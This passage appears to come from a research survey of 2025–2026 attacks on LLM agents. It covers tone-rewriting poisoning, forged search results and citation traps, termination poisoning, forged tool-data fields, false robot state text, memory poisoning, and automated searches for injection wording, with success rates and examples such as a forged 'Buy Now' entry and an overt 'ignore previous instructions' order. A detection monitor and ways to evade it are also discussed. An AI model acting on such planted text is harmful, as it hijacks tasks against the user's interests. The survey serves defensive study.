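Li and Chen compared PI3D with a method that repeatedly adjusts a placement mainly to make it more plausible. They tested three combinations of models and two kinds of camera route in simulated offices, homes and streets. PI3D's average success rate was higher in all six cases, ranging from 57.5% to 66.5%, compared with 48.2% to 62.0% for the other method. PI3D was also rated more plausible in five cases. In the other case, its success rate was 1.7 points higher but its plausibility was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. Twelve people who rated images on a seven-point scale gave PI3D's placements an average of 4.6 and the other method's 3.9.

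PI3D's plausibility term depends only on the object's position and orientation. The text on the object is an overt order to ignore previous instructions and give a false description. A whiteboard that hangs naturally on an office wall can therefore get a perfect plausibility score even though no office would display that message.

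## 2025–2026: Natural text that derails an agent without giving it orders

An attacker can mislead an agent about its sources, its progress or its surroundings instead of giving it an overt order like the one on PI3D's whiteboard. Five teams published attacks of this kind between December 2025 and August 2026. Some disrupt the agent and others hijack it, but in most of them the agent treats its actions throughout as part of the user's task.

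### Changing the tone of a document

Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, start from the idea that agents imitate the tone of what they read. A document full of doubt makes the agent doubtful, so it searches again to settle the matter, while a document written as if everything were obvious leads it to stop checking. In their attack, an LLM rewrites a document in one of these two tones but keeps the names, dates and places. They call the intended effects "analysis paralysis" and "cognitive haste".

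One example is a short biography of the film director Scott Derrickson. Both altered versions keep his date of birth. The hesitant version adds that the primary documentation is fragmentary and that the date needs cross-checking, while the overconfident version adds that any competent reader would see the date's relevance. The facts about Derrickson are unchanged, but the hesitant version contains a new, false claim about the evidence. An agent that believed this claim would have a good reason to search again. The experiments don't distinguish this reasonable response from imitation of the text's tone.

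The attacker cannot see the model or its prompts, but might plant a page that ranks well in search results or edit a Wikipedia article. In the tests, the agent received five documents per question, one of which the attacker had rewritten. The pair tried three agent designs. ReAct is the basic loop, Reflexion adds a step in which the agent criticises its own progress, and Tree of Thoughts generates and scores three candidate thoughts at every step. For comparison, they tested an overt note that ordered the agent to adopt the same style. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

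| Agent design | Tokens, no attack | Tokens, overt note | Tokens, hesitant rewrite | Correct answers, no attack → rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2,100 | 3,900 | 4,300 | 84% → 83% |
| Reflexion | 4,500 | 8,200 | 13,100 | 87% → 85% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 15,200 | 28,500 | 32,400 | 89% → 88% |

The rewrite wasted more tokens than the order in all three agent designs. Zhou and Wang think Reflexion suffered most because its self-criticism step treated the hesitation picked up from the text as a sign that the last answer was inadequate. Accuracy hardly changed, which is the outcome OTora was designed to produce. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 4.4 times in reasoning steps, but the results report tokens, which rose to at most 2.9 times the normal level. The two figures may describe different things, such as a single run and an average.

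The overconfident tone caused errors instead. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 72% accuracy to 55% with ReAct, and by 16 or 17 points with the other designs. The overt note cost it only 11 to 13 points. The agent also used 6% to 11% fewer tokens than usual, so a developer watching for runaway costs would see nothing wrong. (The soft-failure attack DEJA, also from 2026, likewise avoids a visible breakdown.)

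PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injected instructions, flagged 99.2% of the overt notes and none of the rewrites. A defence that paraphrased each document removed the notes but kept the hesitation, which is hard to avoid because a faithful paraphrase preserves any doubt the document expresses.

### A monitor for reasoning style

Since filters on the input missed the attack, Zhou and Wang looked for its effects in the agent's behaviour. They described reasoning style with three numbers computed from the agent's thoughts and actions. They excluded the observations, so the numbers cannot simply reflect the attacker's wording.

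Verification measures how much the agent repeats its searches. With E(q) as a vector that represents the meaning of a query q, and m as the average vector of the earlier queries,

Vₜ = ½ · (cos(E(qₜ), m) + 1).

An agent that keeps rewording the same search has a V near 1. Self-confidence compares words such as "definitely" with words such as "maybe" in the latest thought. If there are c of the former and h of the latter,

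Sₜ = c / (c + h + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A thought with one confident word and three hedges scores about 0.25. The remaining measure, attention, is 1 minus the average cosine distance between all pairs of people, places and other named entities that the agent has mentioned. It falls when the agent wanders off to unrelated subjects.

The monitor, RSP-M, tracks these values during a run and raises an alert when they cross set thresholds. In a paralysed agent, V stays high and S stays low. An honest agent working on a hard question also searches repeatedly, but its confidence rises and falls as it finds clues. The table compares RSP-M with two simpler detectors. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked run higher than a random clean one.

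| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RSP-M | 0.94 | 6.2% |
| An LLM that judges whether the agent is stuck | 0.76 | 31.5% |
| A limit on the number of steps | 0.72 | 42.0% |

The LLM judge often mistook the agent's hesitation for thoroughness. RSP-M is much better, but its 6.2% false-alarm rate is still high if attacks are rare. In 10,000 runs that included 100 attacks, it would raise 95 correct alerts and about 614 false ones, so only 13% of its alerts would be genuine.

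Zhou and Wang did not test an attacker who knows about the monitor. Such an attacker might look for documents that make the agent express doubt in words that are not on the list of hedges. The figures also seem provisional. Zhou and Wang describe self-confidence falling below zero in a sample run, which the formula does not allow, and they write in an appendix that they will provide implementation details "once the experiments are finalized".

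### False search results and citation traps

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, dropped the constraint on facts. Their test harness, POTEMKIN, sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. It runs two kinds of attack, one on what the agent believes and the other on where it goes next.

For the attack on beliefs, agents had to judge whether claims were true, using ten search results of which one, three or five were false. The team measured the drift rate,

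DR = P(r ≠ y | r ≠ ⊥),

where r is the agent's verdict, y is the correct one, and ⊥ means that the agent declined to give a verdict. If an agent is right in 40 runs, wrong in 40 and abstains in 20, the drift rate is 40/80, or 50%. An attack that only made the agent abstain would leave no mark on this measure, although it would be a successful disruption.

Five models from 2024 gave wrong verdicts in 7.9% of cases with clean results. The average drift rate was 40.2% when one result in ten was false, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, so one false result caused most of the drift seen with five. False results in the least conspicuous style, the neutral prose of a news agency, produced a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and 36.9% for vague rumour.

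A smaller experiment varied only how certain otherwise identical claims sounded. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident. For false claims, the wording made little difference (error rates of 43.1% and 45.7%). This fits Zhou and Wang's view that doubt in a text affects an agent independently of the facts, but the percentages imply only about 15 true claims per model. The largest increases, 20 percentage points for two of the models, are three claims each.

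The traps work differently, because the agent doesn't have to believe anything false about the subject it is researching. POTEMKIN adds invented papers to a snapshot of 9,878 real ones. In one example, the user wants a literature review on the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm. The search returns a fake survey that cites two more fake papers, whose references lead back to the survey. The older models entered such traps in 59.1% of runs. When the team varied the quality of the fakes, agents entered the traps in 55.4% of runs with convincing fakes, 53.5% with fakes that had small inconsistencies and 26.4% with fakes that had obvious anomalies.

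Zhan and colleagues describe these agents as collapsing into infinite loops, but the agent went round a trap repeatedly in only 0.9% of runs. Trapped runs averaged 3.8 retrievals, of which 2.0 were of fake papers. The agent then often cited the invented survey as an authority, which could matter more to the user than the wasted retrievals.

A low entry rate doesn't always mean that a model resists the traps, either. Llama-3-70B entered only 5.6% of them, but it opened a paper and followed its references in only eight of 450 runs, and seven of those eight ended in the trap.

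The team repeated both attacks on five newer models, with 81 to 100 valid runs per figure.

| Model | Drift rate, five false results in ten | Runs that entered a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer models were harder to mislead about facts, but most still entered the traps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate but entered a trap in more than half of its runs, so resisting false content doesn't make a model resist false structure. A statistical model trained to predict one attack's success was barely better than chance at predicting the other's, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.58.

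The paper's abstract goes further and states that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. The table doesn't support that, because the two models with the lowest drift rates also entered the fewest traps.

### Persuading the agent that it has not finished

The model that does an agent's task usually also decides when to stop, judging whether the task is complete from a context that includes text written by strangers. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on this judgement, which it calls termination poisoning, and presents ten templates for them. Some tell the agent that it has covered only part of the topic or is almost done. Others praise its progress, give it a mediocre score for thoroughness, remind it of the effort it has already spent, or make every check depend on another check.

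The team tested the templates on eight models with 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. They measured step amplification, the number of steps an agent took under attack divided by the number it took without the attack. It averaged 2.33 across the models, from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Praise was the most effective template (2.71), slightly ahead of a forged system directive (2.56), and circular dependencies were the least effective (1.99).

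These templates only loosely count as attacks without orders, because the full text of each of the ten contains an instruction to the agent, such as to keep exploring or verify a claim. However, the instructions are for more work on the user's own task, which an agent has less reason to refuse than the order to loop in *Breaking Agents*.

Agents were harder to derail on tasks whose answers they could check. The forged directive multiplied steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics. Once an agent has confirmed a calculation, a demand for further verification gives it little to do. On history questions, where an agent can always consult another source, praise multiplied steps by 3.71.

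The pattern has exceptions, and each category contains only eight to ten questions. Praise achieved just 1.68 on science questions, and general knowledge questions were also fairly resistant. It probably helps if the agent can easily confirm the answer itself. Having a single right answer doesn't seem to be enough. In one of the paper's case studies, the question was which baseball player drew the most walks for the Yankees in 1977, and the attack still doubled the number of steps.

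The automated attack that gives the paper its name tailors the text to the agent and the task. It first runs the agent on four trivial questions, each with and without an injection that probes one weakness, such as deference to authority. If the injection multiplies the number of steps by a, the agent's vulnerability score is min(a/5, 1). In the paper's example, GPT-4o takes two steps to name the largest ocean and eight with an injected request to verify its own verification, so a = 4 and the score is 0.8.

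An LLM then writes candidate texts that exploit whatever scored highest and picks one partly for how natural it would look in the material the agent retrieves. If the agent still stops early, the LLM reads a record of the run, works out what went wrong and tries again. It keeps successful texts as patterns for later tasks.

This raised the average amplification to 3.57, compared with 2.61 for the best fixed template for each model. A case study suggests that here too, text that fits the task better is a stronger attack. When the user asked which two ASEAN capitals are furthest apart, a generic demand for better coverage barely affected GPT-4o, which finished in seven steps. A text that mentioned the capitals and the distances between them kept it going for 24 steps, mostly visiting websites in search of a table of distances.

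Xu and colleagues report that the method at least doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of combinations of model and task. A combination counted as a success if any of 20 rounds worked, with up to three attempts per round. The attacker also needs the record of each failed run, which in practice requires a similar agent to test on. The team simulated the tools and measured steps instead of accuracy, so the effect on the answers is unknown.

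### Forging the fields an agent trusts

In the dentist example, the app supplies the reviewer's name and a stranger supplies the review. The model reads both in a single sequence, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) exploit in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The attacker fills an untrusted field with text that imitates the format of a complete record, including the trusted fields. For example, an email tool may return one message from a stranger, but the model reads it as two messages, the second from the user's colleague.

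Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data, and A the attacker's addition to U. An ordinary injection succeeds when the model M responds as if A were part of the instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U),

so the model treats A as something the tool itself reported.

Attackers have long used punctuation to break out of data fields in databases and web pages. A conventional parser responds only to the exact characters, but a language model also responds to approximations. Tools often escape quotation marks inside a text so that a parser won't treat them as the end of the field, but the models still treated the escaped marks as real boundaries. Across six models, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON records and in 33.3% to 100% with summaries of web pages.

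The team also demonstrated the attack on commercial agents. A browser agent typically receives a numbered list of the elements on a page and clicks one by giving its number. In one demonstration, a product review contains a line that looks like a list entry for a button to read more, but has the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent tries to click it to read more reviews, the software buys the product. This kind of attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

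The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were vulnerable to two other forgeries. In one, a user asks the agent to apply the fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and a stranger posts a comment containing text forged to look like a second comment, written by a maintainer. The forged comment suggests a command but doesn't have to order the agent to run it, because the user has already asked for the maintainer's fix. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contains a forged record of a tool call that retrieved harmless code. The agent treats the change as already inspected and merges it.

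All of these are hijackings, but the agent never departs from the user's task as it understands it. Asking the user for permission helped little, because the coding agents justified the action with the same forged facts, and Claude in Chrome didn't identify the element when it asked for permission to click.

Defences that separate instructions from data did little to stop forged data either. Against the strongest of these defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents also need a boundary between trusted and untrusted data.

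### False state text for robots, and the gap between plans and actions

An LLM that plans for a robot often works from a written description of the scene. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, attack this description with a method called ESTI. At step t, the planner receives the user's instruction and a state

Sₜ = ⟨Oₜ, Rₜ, Qₜ, Fₜ⟩,

which lists the objects and their attributes (O), the relations between them (R), what the robot can do with them and at what stage of the task (Q), and feedback from earlier actions (F). The attacker alters only the records that bear on a goal chosen in advance. The altered state must have the same fields as before and mention only objects that exist and actions that the robot supports, and the altered records must not contradict one another. In one simulated kitchen, a user asks for bread and the robot picks up a tomato.

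This attacker needs more access than someone who posts a review. Liu and colleagues assume that corrupted information can enter through the robot's perception, stored state or feedback, but don't specify how an attacker would insert it.

The team scored the plan and the outcome separately. The table averages results across three simulators and includes only tasks that the robot completed when there was no attack.

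| Planner | Plan adopts the attacker's goal | Robot achieves the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |

More than half of DeepSeek's corrupted plans failed, for example because an object was out of reach or the plan left out a necessary earlier step, such as opening a cupboard before putting something in it. GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal less often than the other models but achieved it about as often, so counting only corrupted plans would have made it look safer than it was.

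Part of the gap may be due to the robots' general unreliability. With no attack, DeepSeek completed only 25% to 69% of the users' tasks, depending on the simulator. Liu and colleagues checked that every attacker's goal involved existing objects and supported actions, but they don't report how often the robot achieved these goals when a user requested them. It might have failed at some of them even then. AgentDojo does check whether agents can complete its attack tasks when a user requests them.

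The execution score also understates disruption. If a robot goes for the tomato but fails to grasp it, the attack doesn't count as a success, but the user still doesn't get the bread. In the ProgPrompt simulator with DeepSeek, overt orders changed the robot's sequence of actions more than ESTI did (by 4.59 on the team's measure, against 3.01) but achieved the attacker's goal less often (32% against 47%). An attacker who wanted only disruption might therefore prefer overt orders, if nobody was reading the state text.

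The team also made a real humanoid robot leave its planned route and walk towards a computer. They wrote the robot's state description by hand, so the demonstration shows that false text can change the robot's movement, but not that its perception can be corrupted to produce that text.

A software agent faces fewer physical obstacles than a robot in carrying out a decision. If a browser agent chooses the wrong button, the click normally goes through. A corrupted decision is therefore more likely to cause harm in a software agent, unless the agent's software or its user stops the action.

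### What the attacks preserve, and who measured perplexity

| Attack | What stays the same | What is false | Does the text give an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-Style Poisoning | Names, dates and places | How certain they are | No |
| False search results (POTEMKIN) | The format, and a neutral tone in the strongest version | The facts | No |
| Citation traps (POTEMKIN) | The format of a citation database | The papers and their references | No |
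| LoopTrap | The user's task | How much of it remains | Yes, to do more of the same task |
| Agent data injection | The user's task and the format of records | A sender, an identifier or a tool result | It need not |
| ESTI | Fields, objects and possible actions | Attributes, relations or feedback | No |

The attacks that keep the text's format and tone have to change its facts, but one attack keeps the facts and has to change the tone instead. A defence that checks only the facts or only the tone will therefore miss some attacks. For example, fact-checking the date in Derrickson's biography would not expose the hesitant version.

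An injection written like ordinary data lacks the authority of a command, but a false record can gain authority from the field it appears in. Liu and colleagues tested this in an ablation, apparently using DeepSeek in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. The full attack corrupted every plan, compared with 88% for an overt order in the same simulator. The attack's rate fell to 12.5% when the team no longer matched the false evidence to the kind of field that would normally hold it, and to 37.5% when they let the altered records contradict one another.

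These attacks depend on looking natural, but researchers have seldom measured how predictable the text is. Zhou and Wang, Xu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues report no perplexities. An LLM wrote the hesitant and overconfident documents, so their perplexity would probably be low. The perplexity of a forged record is harder to guess, because forged records, like genuine ones, are full of punctuation and arbitrary identifiers.

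Zhan and colleagues tested a perplexity filter but give no perplexity scores for the texts themselves. The filter cut the success rate of false search results from 41% to 22% and of citation traps from 48.5% to 0%. It also lowered the agents' completion rate on honest tasks from 83% to 48%, or to 58% when the team raised the threshold from 50 to 100.

The zero success rate is not good evidence that fake papers have high perplexity, because prompts that told agents to scrutinise tool outputs also reduced the traps' success to zero without measuring perplexity. Those prompts lowered honest completion to 54%. The team found that agents under these defences became overcautious and rejected legitimate results. An agent that stops following references will avoid every citation trap, whether or not it can recognise a fake paper.

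## 2025–2026: Injected instructions fitted to the agent's task

False facts and a hesitant tone can mislead an agent about its task, but they seldom lead it to do something the task doesn't call for, such as inviting a stranger to the company's Slack team. An attacker who wants such an action usually has to ask for it. Since 2025, several teams have studied how to word the request so that the agent accepts it. Some tie the request to the user's task, and others use a program that tries different wordings until one works.

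### Why emphatic commands lost force

AgentDojo's standard injection is written as a message from the user, is marked as important and tells the agent to do the attacker's task before anything else. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such emphatic commands succeed 5.56% of the time on AgentDojo, even with no defence in place. The paper doesn't name the model behind this figure, and its own comparison shows that success rates depend heavily on the model. The last column gives results for the paper's alternative, which leads the agent to the attacker's task in several steps.

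| Model | One emphatic message | Gradual attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for why emphatic commands are weak. The commands have nothing to do with the user's task, so the agent has little reason to attend to them. Their tone also resembles that of known injections, so the model or a separate filter can easily recognise them. A calmer tone would help only with the second problem.

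In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how agents responded to injections that they had read but that had failed. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of these injections and openly refused the rest. GPT-4o ignored 81.3%, refused 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out the other 18%. This suggests that more injections fail because they are irrelevant to the task than because the agent recognises them as attacks, although an agent may also recognise an attack without mentioning it.

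### Reaching the attacker's goal in steps

In AgentLAB's gradual attack, an LLM lists the tool calls that the user's task and the attacker's task each require, then looks for a call that could connect them. For example, if the user wants to add an event to a calendar and the attacker wants the agent to send an email, the connecting call could be an inbox search. The agent could reasonably search the inbox while arranging an event, and a message it finds there can give it a reason to send an email.

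The attacker writes one text to get the agent to search the inbox and another to get it to send the email, then runs the agent and reads its tool calls and reasoning. The attacker rewrites the first text if the agent never searched, or the second if it searched but sent nothing. Texts that work become examples for later attacks. This requires more access than someone posting a review would have, because the attacker must control several observations and read the agent's reasoning.

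The table doesn't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the rewriting, because the emphatic message was fixed in advance. In a separate test, success on GPT-4o rose to about 80% as the team raised the limit to five turns, while extra rounds of rewriting helped less.

A gradual attack need not look natural. In the published example, the user asks the agent to read a web page. The page says that the agent first needs two codes, one of them in a colleague's inbox. A message in the inbox cites an invented policy to make the code seem legitimate, and another page shows an error that the agent can supposedly fix by adding and removing a Slack user. The texts also include fake versions of the markers that separate speakers in a chat. Each step has a stated reason, but anyone who opened the page would see that something was wrong.

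Another AgentLAB attack comes closer to ordinary text because it uses sales talk, which shoppers expect on a product page. The attacker adds it to the search results and product pages seen by a shopping agent that has been told to keep costs down. In one case, the agent bought a $49.99 shirt instead of a $13.71 one. This kind of attack succeeded in 73.7% of cases on GPT-5.1, 15.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But some of the attacker's texts also claimed that the user had changed their mind, or directly told the agent to ignore the price, so the rates don't measure the effect of sales talk alone.

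AgentLAB's attack on agents with long-term memory includes plausibility in its objective. The attacker hides a statement of at most 15 words in an email or code comment, hoping that the memory software will store it as a user preference. An LLM rates how much the statement resembles a genuine preference, and the attacker discards any that score below 3.5 out of 5. The search weights this resemblance at 0.4 and the effect on the agent at 0.6. The attack succeeded in 38.8% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every injected task in a separate test. The two tests measure different things, because a planted memory succeeds if the agent later goes along with a risky request that it would normally refuse.

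### Searching for better wording

AgentVigil, AutoInject and IterInject automate the search for an injection that works. They need only black-box access, but most attempts fail, and failure alone does not indicate how to improve the next attempt. Each method addresses this problem differently.

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program mutated inputs until something breaks. The search starts from handwritten templates with gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each round it picks a template, and a helper LLM shortens, expands, rephrases or imitates it, or crosses it with another. The result is then tested on a sample of tasks. Its score is the share of tasks on which the attack worked, plus a bonus for tasks on which no earlier template had worked. A template that works on one unusual task can therefore be kept even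 if its average success rate is low.

To choose the next template, AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1, which in its usual form picks the highest value of

s + c·√(ln N / n),

where s is the template's score, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of trials, and c sets how much the search favours the unfamiliar. Suppose N is 20 and c is √2. A template that scores 0.5 after 10 trials gets 0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27, while one that scores 0.3 after 2 trials gets 0.3 + 1.73 = 2.03. The search picks the second because its low score might be bad luck.

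AutoInject, by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trains a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write the attack. The model adds a suffix of up to 30 tokens to a fixed, overt instruction. It writes eight suffixes at a time, and training makes it more likely to write those that earned more than the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where Rᵢ is the reward for suffix i. If all eight fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. AutoInject therefore asks a second LLM to compare each suffix with the best one so far, and takes the probability p that this LLM gives to the new suffix being better. The reward is

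R = 0.7·a + 0.3·u + γ·p,

where a is 1 if the attack succeeded and u is 1 if the agent completed the user's task. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 as the attacker uses up a budget of 260 attempts. Early on, two failed suffixes that left the user's task intact, with p at 0.6 and 0.2, would earn 0.78 and 0.46. The model now has something to learn from, though only another model's guess about which failure came closer.

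*IterInject*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses a diagnosis of each attempt instead of a score. The attacker first disguises the injected text, for example as a system reminder, a configuration setting or an error message. After each run, simple rules label the attempt as successful, partial, detected or ignored, and add a description of what the agent did. An LLM reads this along with the record of earlier attempts and rewrites the text. When a whole batch of disguises fails, another LLM uses the failures to devise a new one.

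The advice to the rewriting LLM depends on the label. If the agent detected the injection, the advice is to hide it better or change its format. If the agent ignored it, the advice is to make it more authoritative and persuasive. These changes conflict, because a more authoritative text is also more conspicuous.

### What the searches achieved

The table compares each search with handwritten texts on the same cases. The handwritten figure for AutoInject is for the best of six templates on that model, while the one for IterInject is the average over five.

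| Search | Model | Handwritten text | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | o3-mini | 38% | 71% |
| AgentVigil | GPT-4o (web tasks) | 36% | 60% or 70% |
| AutoInject | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| AutoInject | GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 50.4% |
| AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoInject | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 39.6% |
| AutoInject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks) | 5.7% | 12.6% |
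| AutoInject | GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| IterInject | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| IterInject | Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| IterInject | MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| IterInject | GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% |

All the rows are for AgentDojo except the web tasks, which come from the VWA-adv benchmark. Wang and colleagues give 70% for these tasks in their text and 60% in their tables. IterInject's gains were much larger on a sample of InjecAgent cases. InjecAgent's own texts succeeded in at most 3.6% of cases on any of the four models, while IterInject reached 33% on GLM-5.1 and 90% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

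Better wording accounts for only part of these gains. AgentVigil's starting collection already succeeded in 63% of cases on o3-mini, so the search added 8 percentage points. AutoInject had up to 260 attempts per case. On banking tasks against GPT-4.1-nano, an easy target, sampling suffixes from the untrained model with no comparisons had a 90.5% success rate, compared with 97.7% for the full method. Training and comparisons mattered more against GPT-5-nano, where they raised the rate from 17.4% to 36.6%.

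IterInject also tested its own version of AgentVigil, which scored 0.7 points higher than IterInject on GLM-5.1 and 8.6 points lower on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison was uneven, because AgentVigil had seven rounds of three mutations for each AgentDojo case, while IterInject could make up to seven attempts with each of ten disguises. An ablation on Qwen3.5-27B gives better evidence that the diagnosis helps. On InjecAgent's directly harmful tasks, the original text never succeeded, while a disguise alone succeeded 24% of the time, rewriting alone 18%, and the two together 67%.

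An injected prompt tuned to one model often fails on another. On tasks that AgentVigil's search had not used, at least one of its five best prompts succeeded in 65% of cases on o3-mini, 19% on GPT-4o and 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Handwritten prompts succeeded more often on GPT-4o (25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8%).

GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of user tasks with no attack and apparently 90.2% under AutoInject's attacks. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute the increase to the reward for completing the user's task, but they count a task as completed if any successful attack left it intact, so the agent had many chances under attack. When they reused suffixes on eight new pairs of user and attacker tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the attacker's task in 55.8% of runs but completed the user's in 6.7%, down from 50%. An attacker who cannot tune the text to the task may therefore disrupt the user's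 task while hijacking the agent.

### How natural the resulting texts are

None of the three searches rewards text for fitting in among ordinary observations. AgentVigil's helper LLM probably writes fluent English, but the templates it starts from include role play and fake delimiters. Wang and colleagues put the resulting text in a customer review on a copy of a real shopping platform. When a user asked which reviewers of a screen protector had mentioned fingerprints, the agent went to a web address the attacker had chosen. No shopper or moderator looked at the review, so it only had to fool the agent.

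AutoInject's suffixes are mostly nonsense. The examples given to the small model were strings of unrelated words and symbols, and the comparing LLM was instructed to judge effectiveness and disregard text quality. One family of suffixes repeats the word "allelujah". One such suffix worked on 70 of 949 pairs of tasks (7.4%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash but on only 2 with GPT-5-nano. The paper gives two different descriptions of the fixed instruction that precedes the suffix, so it is hard to tell how much the nonsense adds. Without a suffix, one of these instructions works on 0.5% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other on 23.6%.

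In 190 AgentDojo cases, IterInject's attack succeeded only after rewriting. The successful text was a forged system reminder in 47 of these cases, a plain request in 46, and text made to look like data in 18. IterInject also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, running on the open model MiniMax-M2.1 with every tool call approved automatically. Two attempts to order the agent to output a certain phrase did not fully work. The third described the phrase as the required format of the answer, and the agent complied. Format requirements are normal in files, and IterInject reports the same shift from command to specification in several successful attacks.

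IterInject achieved 5 of 9 goals on Claude Code, compared with 1 for the bare instruction, but some of these successes may not be real. One text meant to make the agent read a protected file already contained typical lines from that file, so the agent could have copied them without opening the file.

The attacker's goal seems to matter as much as the wording. Averaged over the four models, IterInject succeeded in 53.7% of AgentDojo's banking cases and 36.4% of its Slack cases, but only 17.3% of travel cases and 11.1% of office cases. The team suggests that the attacker's tasks in banking and Slack look more like user requests. Handwritten texts also did far better in banking than in office cases on every model, so the search didn't create that difference.

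### Attention and a threshold for compliance

To find out why some texts work, Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-27B in 90 AgentDojo cases. The attack had succeeded in 28, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. They measured the model's total attention to the injected text's tokens just before it began to respond. In layers 31 to 47 of the model's 64, successful injections received substantially more attention than failed ones, and rewriting a text tended to increase the attention it received. The search had no access to these values, so it seems to have found texts that draw more attention by using only the agent's behaviour.

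The model's next-token entropy was low both when the attack succeeded and when it failed, and high only when it partly succeeded. Chen and colleagues conclude that compliance has a threshold and that the model's predictions are uncertain only near it.

They then blocked attention from the final position to the injected text. Doing this in layers 31 to 47 stopped 9 of the 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. They also added a constant b to the attention scores of the injected tokens, which multiplies those tokens' weights by e^b before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one.

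| Constant added | Cases | Cases in which the agent's behaviour flipped |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 28 successful attacks | 10 (36%) |
| −5 | 28 successful attacks | 6 (21%) |
| +5 | 32 failed attacks | 8 (25%) |
| +10 | 32 failed attacks | 15 (47%) |

This is good evidence that attention in these layers affects compliance, but attention there can't be the whole explanation. A constant of −10 divides a token's weight by about 22,000, yet almost two-thirds of the successful attacks still worked. The injected instruction may have influenced the model through other layers, or through later tokens that already carried information from it. With +10, the injected text must have dominated attention in those layers, but more than half of the failed attacks still failed. The number of flipped cases also rises gradually with the constant, which is compatible with a sharp threshold only if the threshold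 differs from case to case.

### Harmless requests that fit the task

The searches change wording, disguise and tone together, so they can't isolate the effect of plausibility. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with TAB, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The user's request leaves out information the agent needs. This information, called the cue, is in a file or command output that the agent is likely to read, next to a distractor, a harmless request unrelated to the user's goal. An LLM phrases the cue and the distractor to match the file's usual style.

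In one task, the user wants to recover missing data from a database. The cue states that a log file is damaged and gives the number of records it should hold. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Claude Opus 4.7 used the cue and declined to follow the distractor because it hadn't come from the user. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the cue but also followed the distractor.

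Mavali and colleagues made three versions of the distractors. The first contained nothing specific to the task, the second matched only the surrounding files, and the third was highly relevant to the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the distractors it saw in the first version, 68% in the second and 50% in the third. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. The requests were harmless and unnecessary in all three versions, so the most likely reason for the drop is that the later versions looked more like part of the task.

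The neighbouring cue also mattered. When the team removed it and left the distractor alone, the two models carried out the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Useful information beside a request apparently makes the request more credible. An attacker could exploit this by posting a comment that solves a problem and ends with a request.

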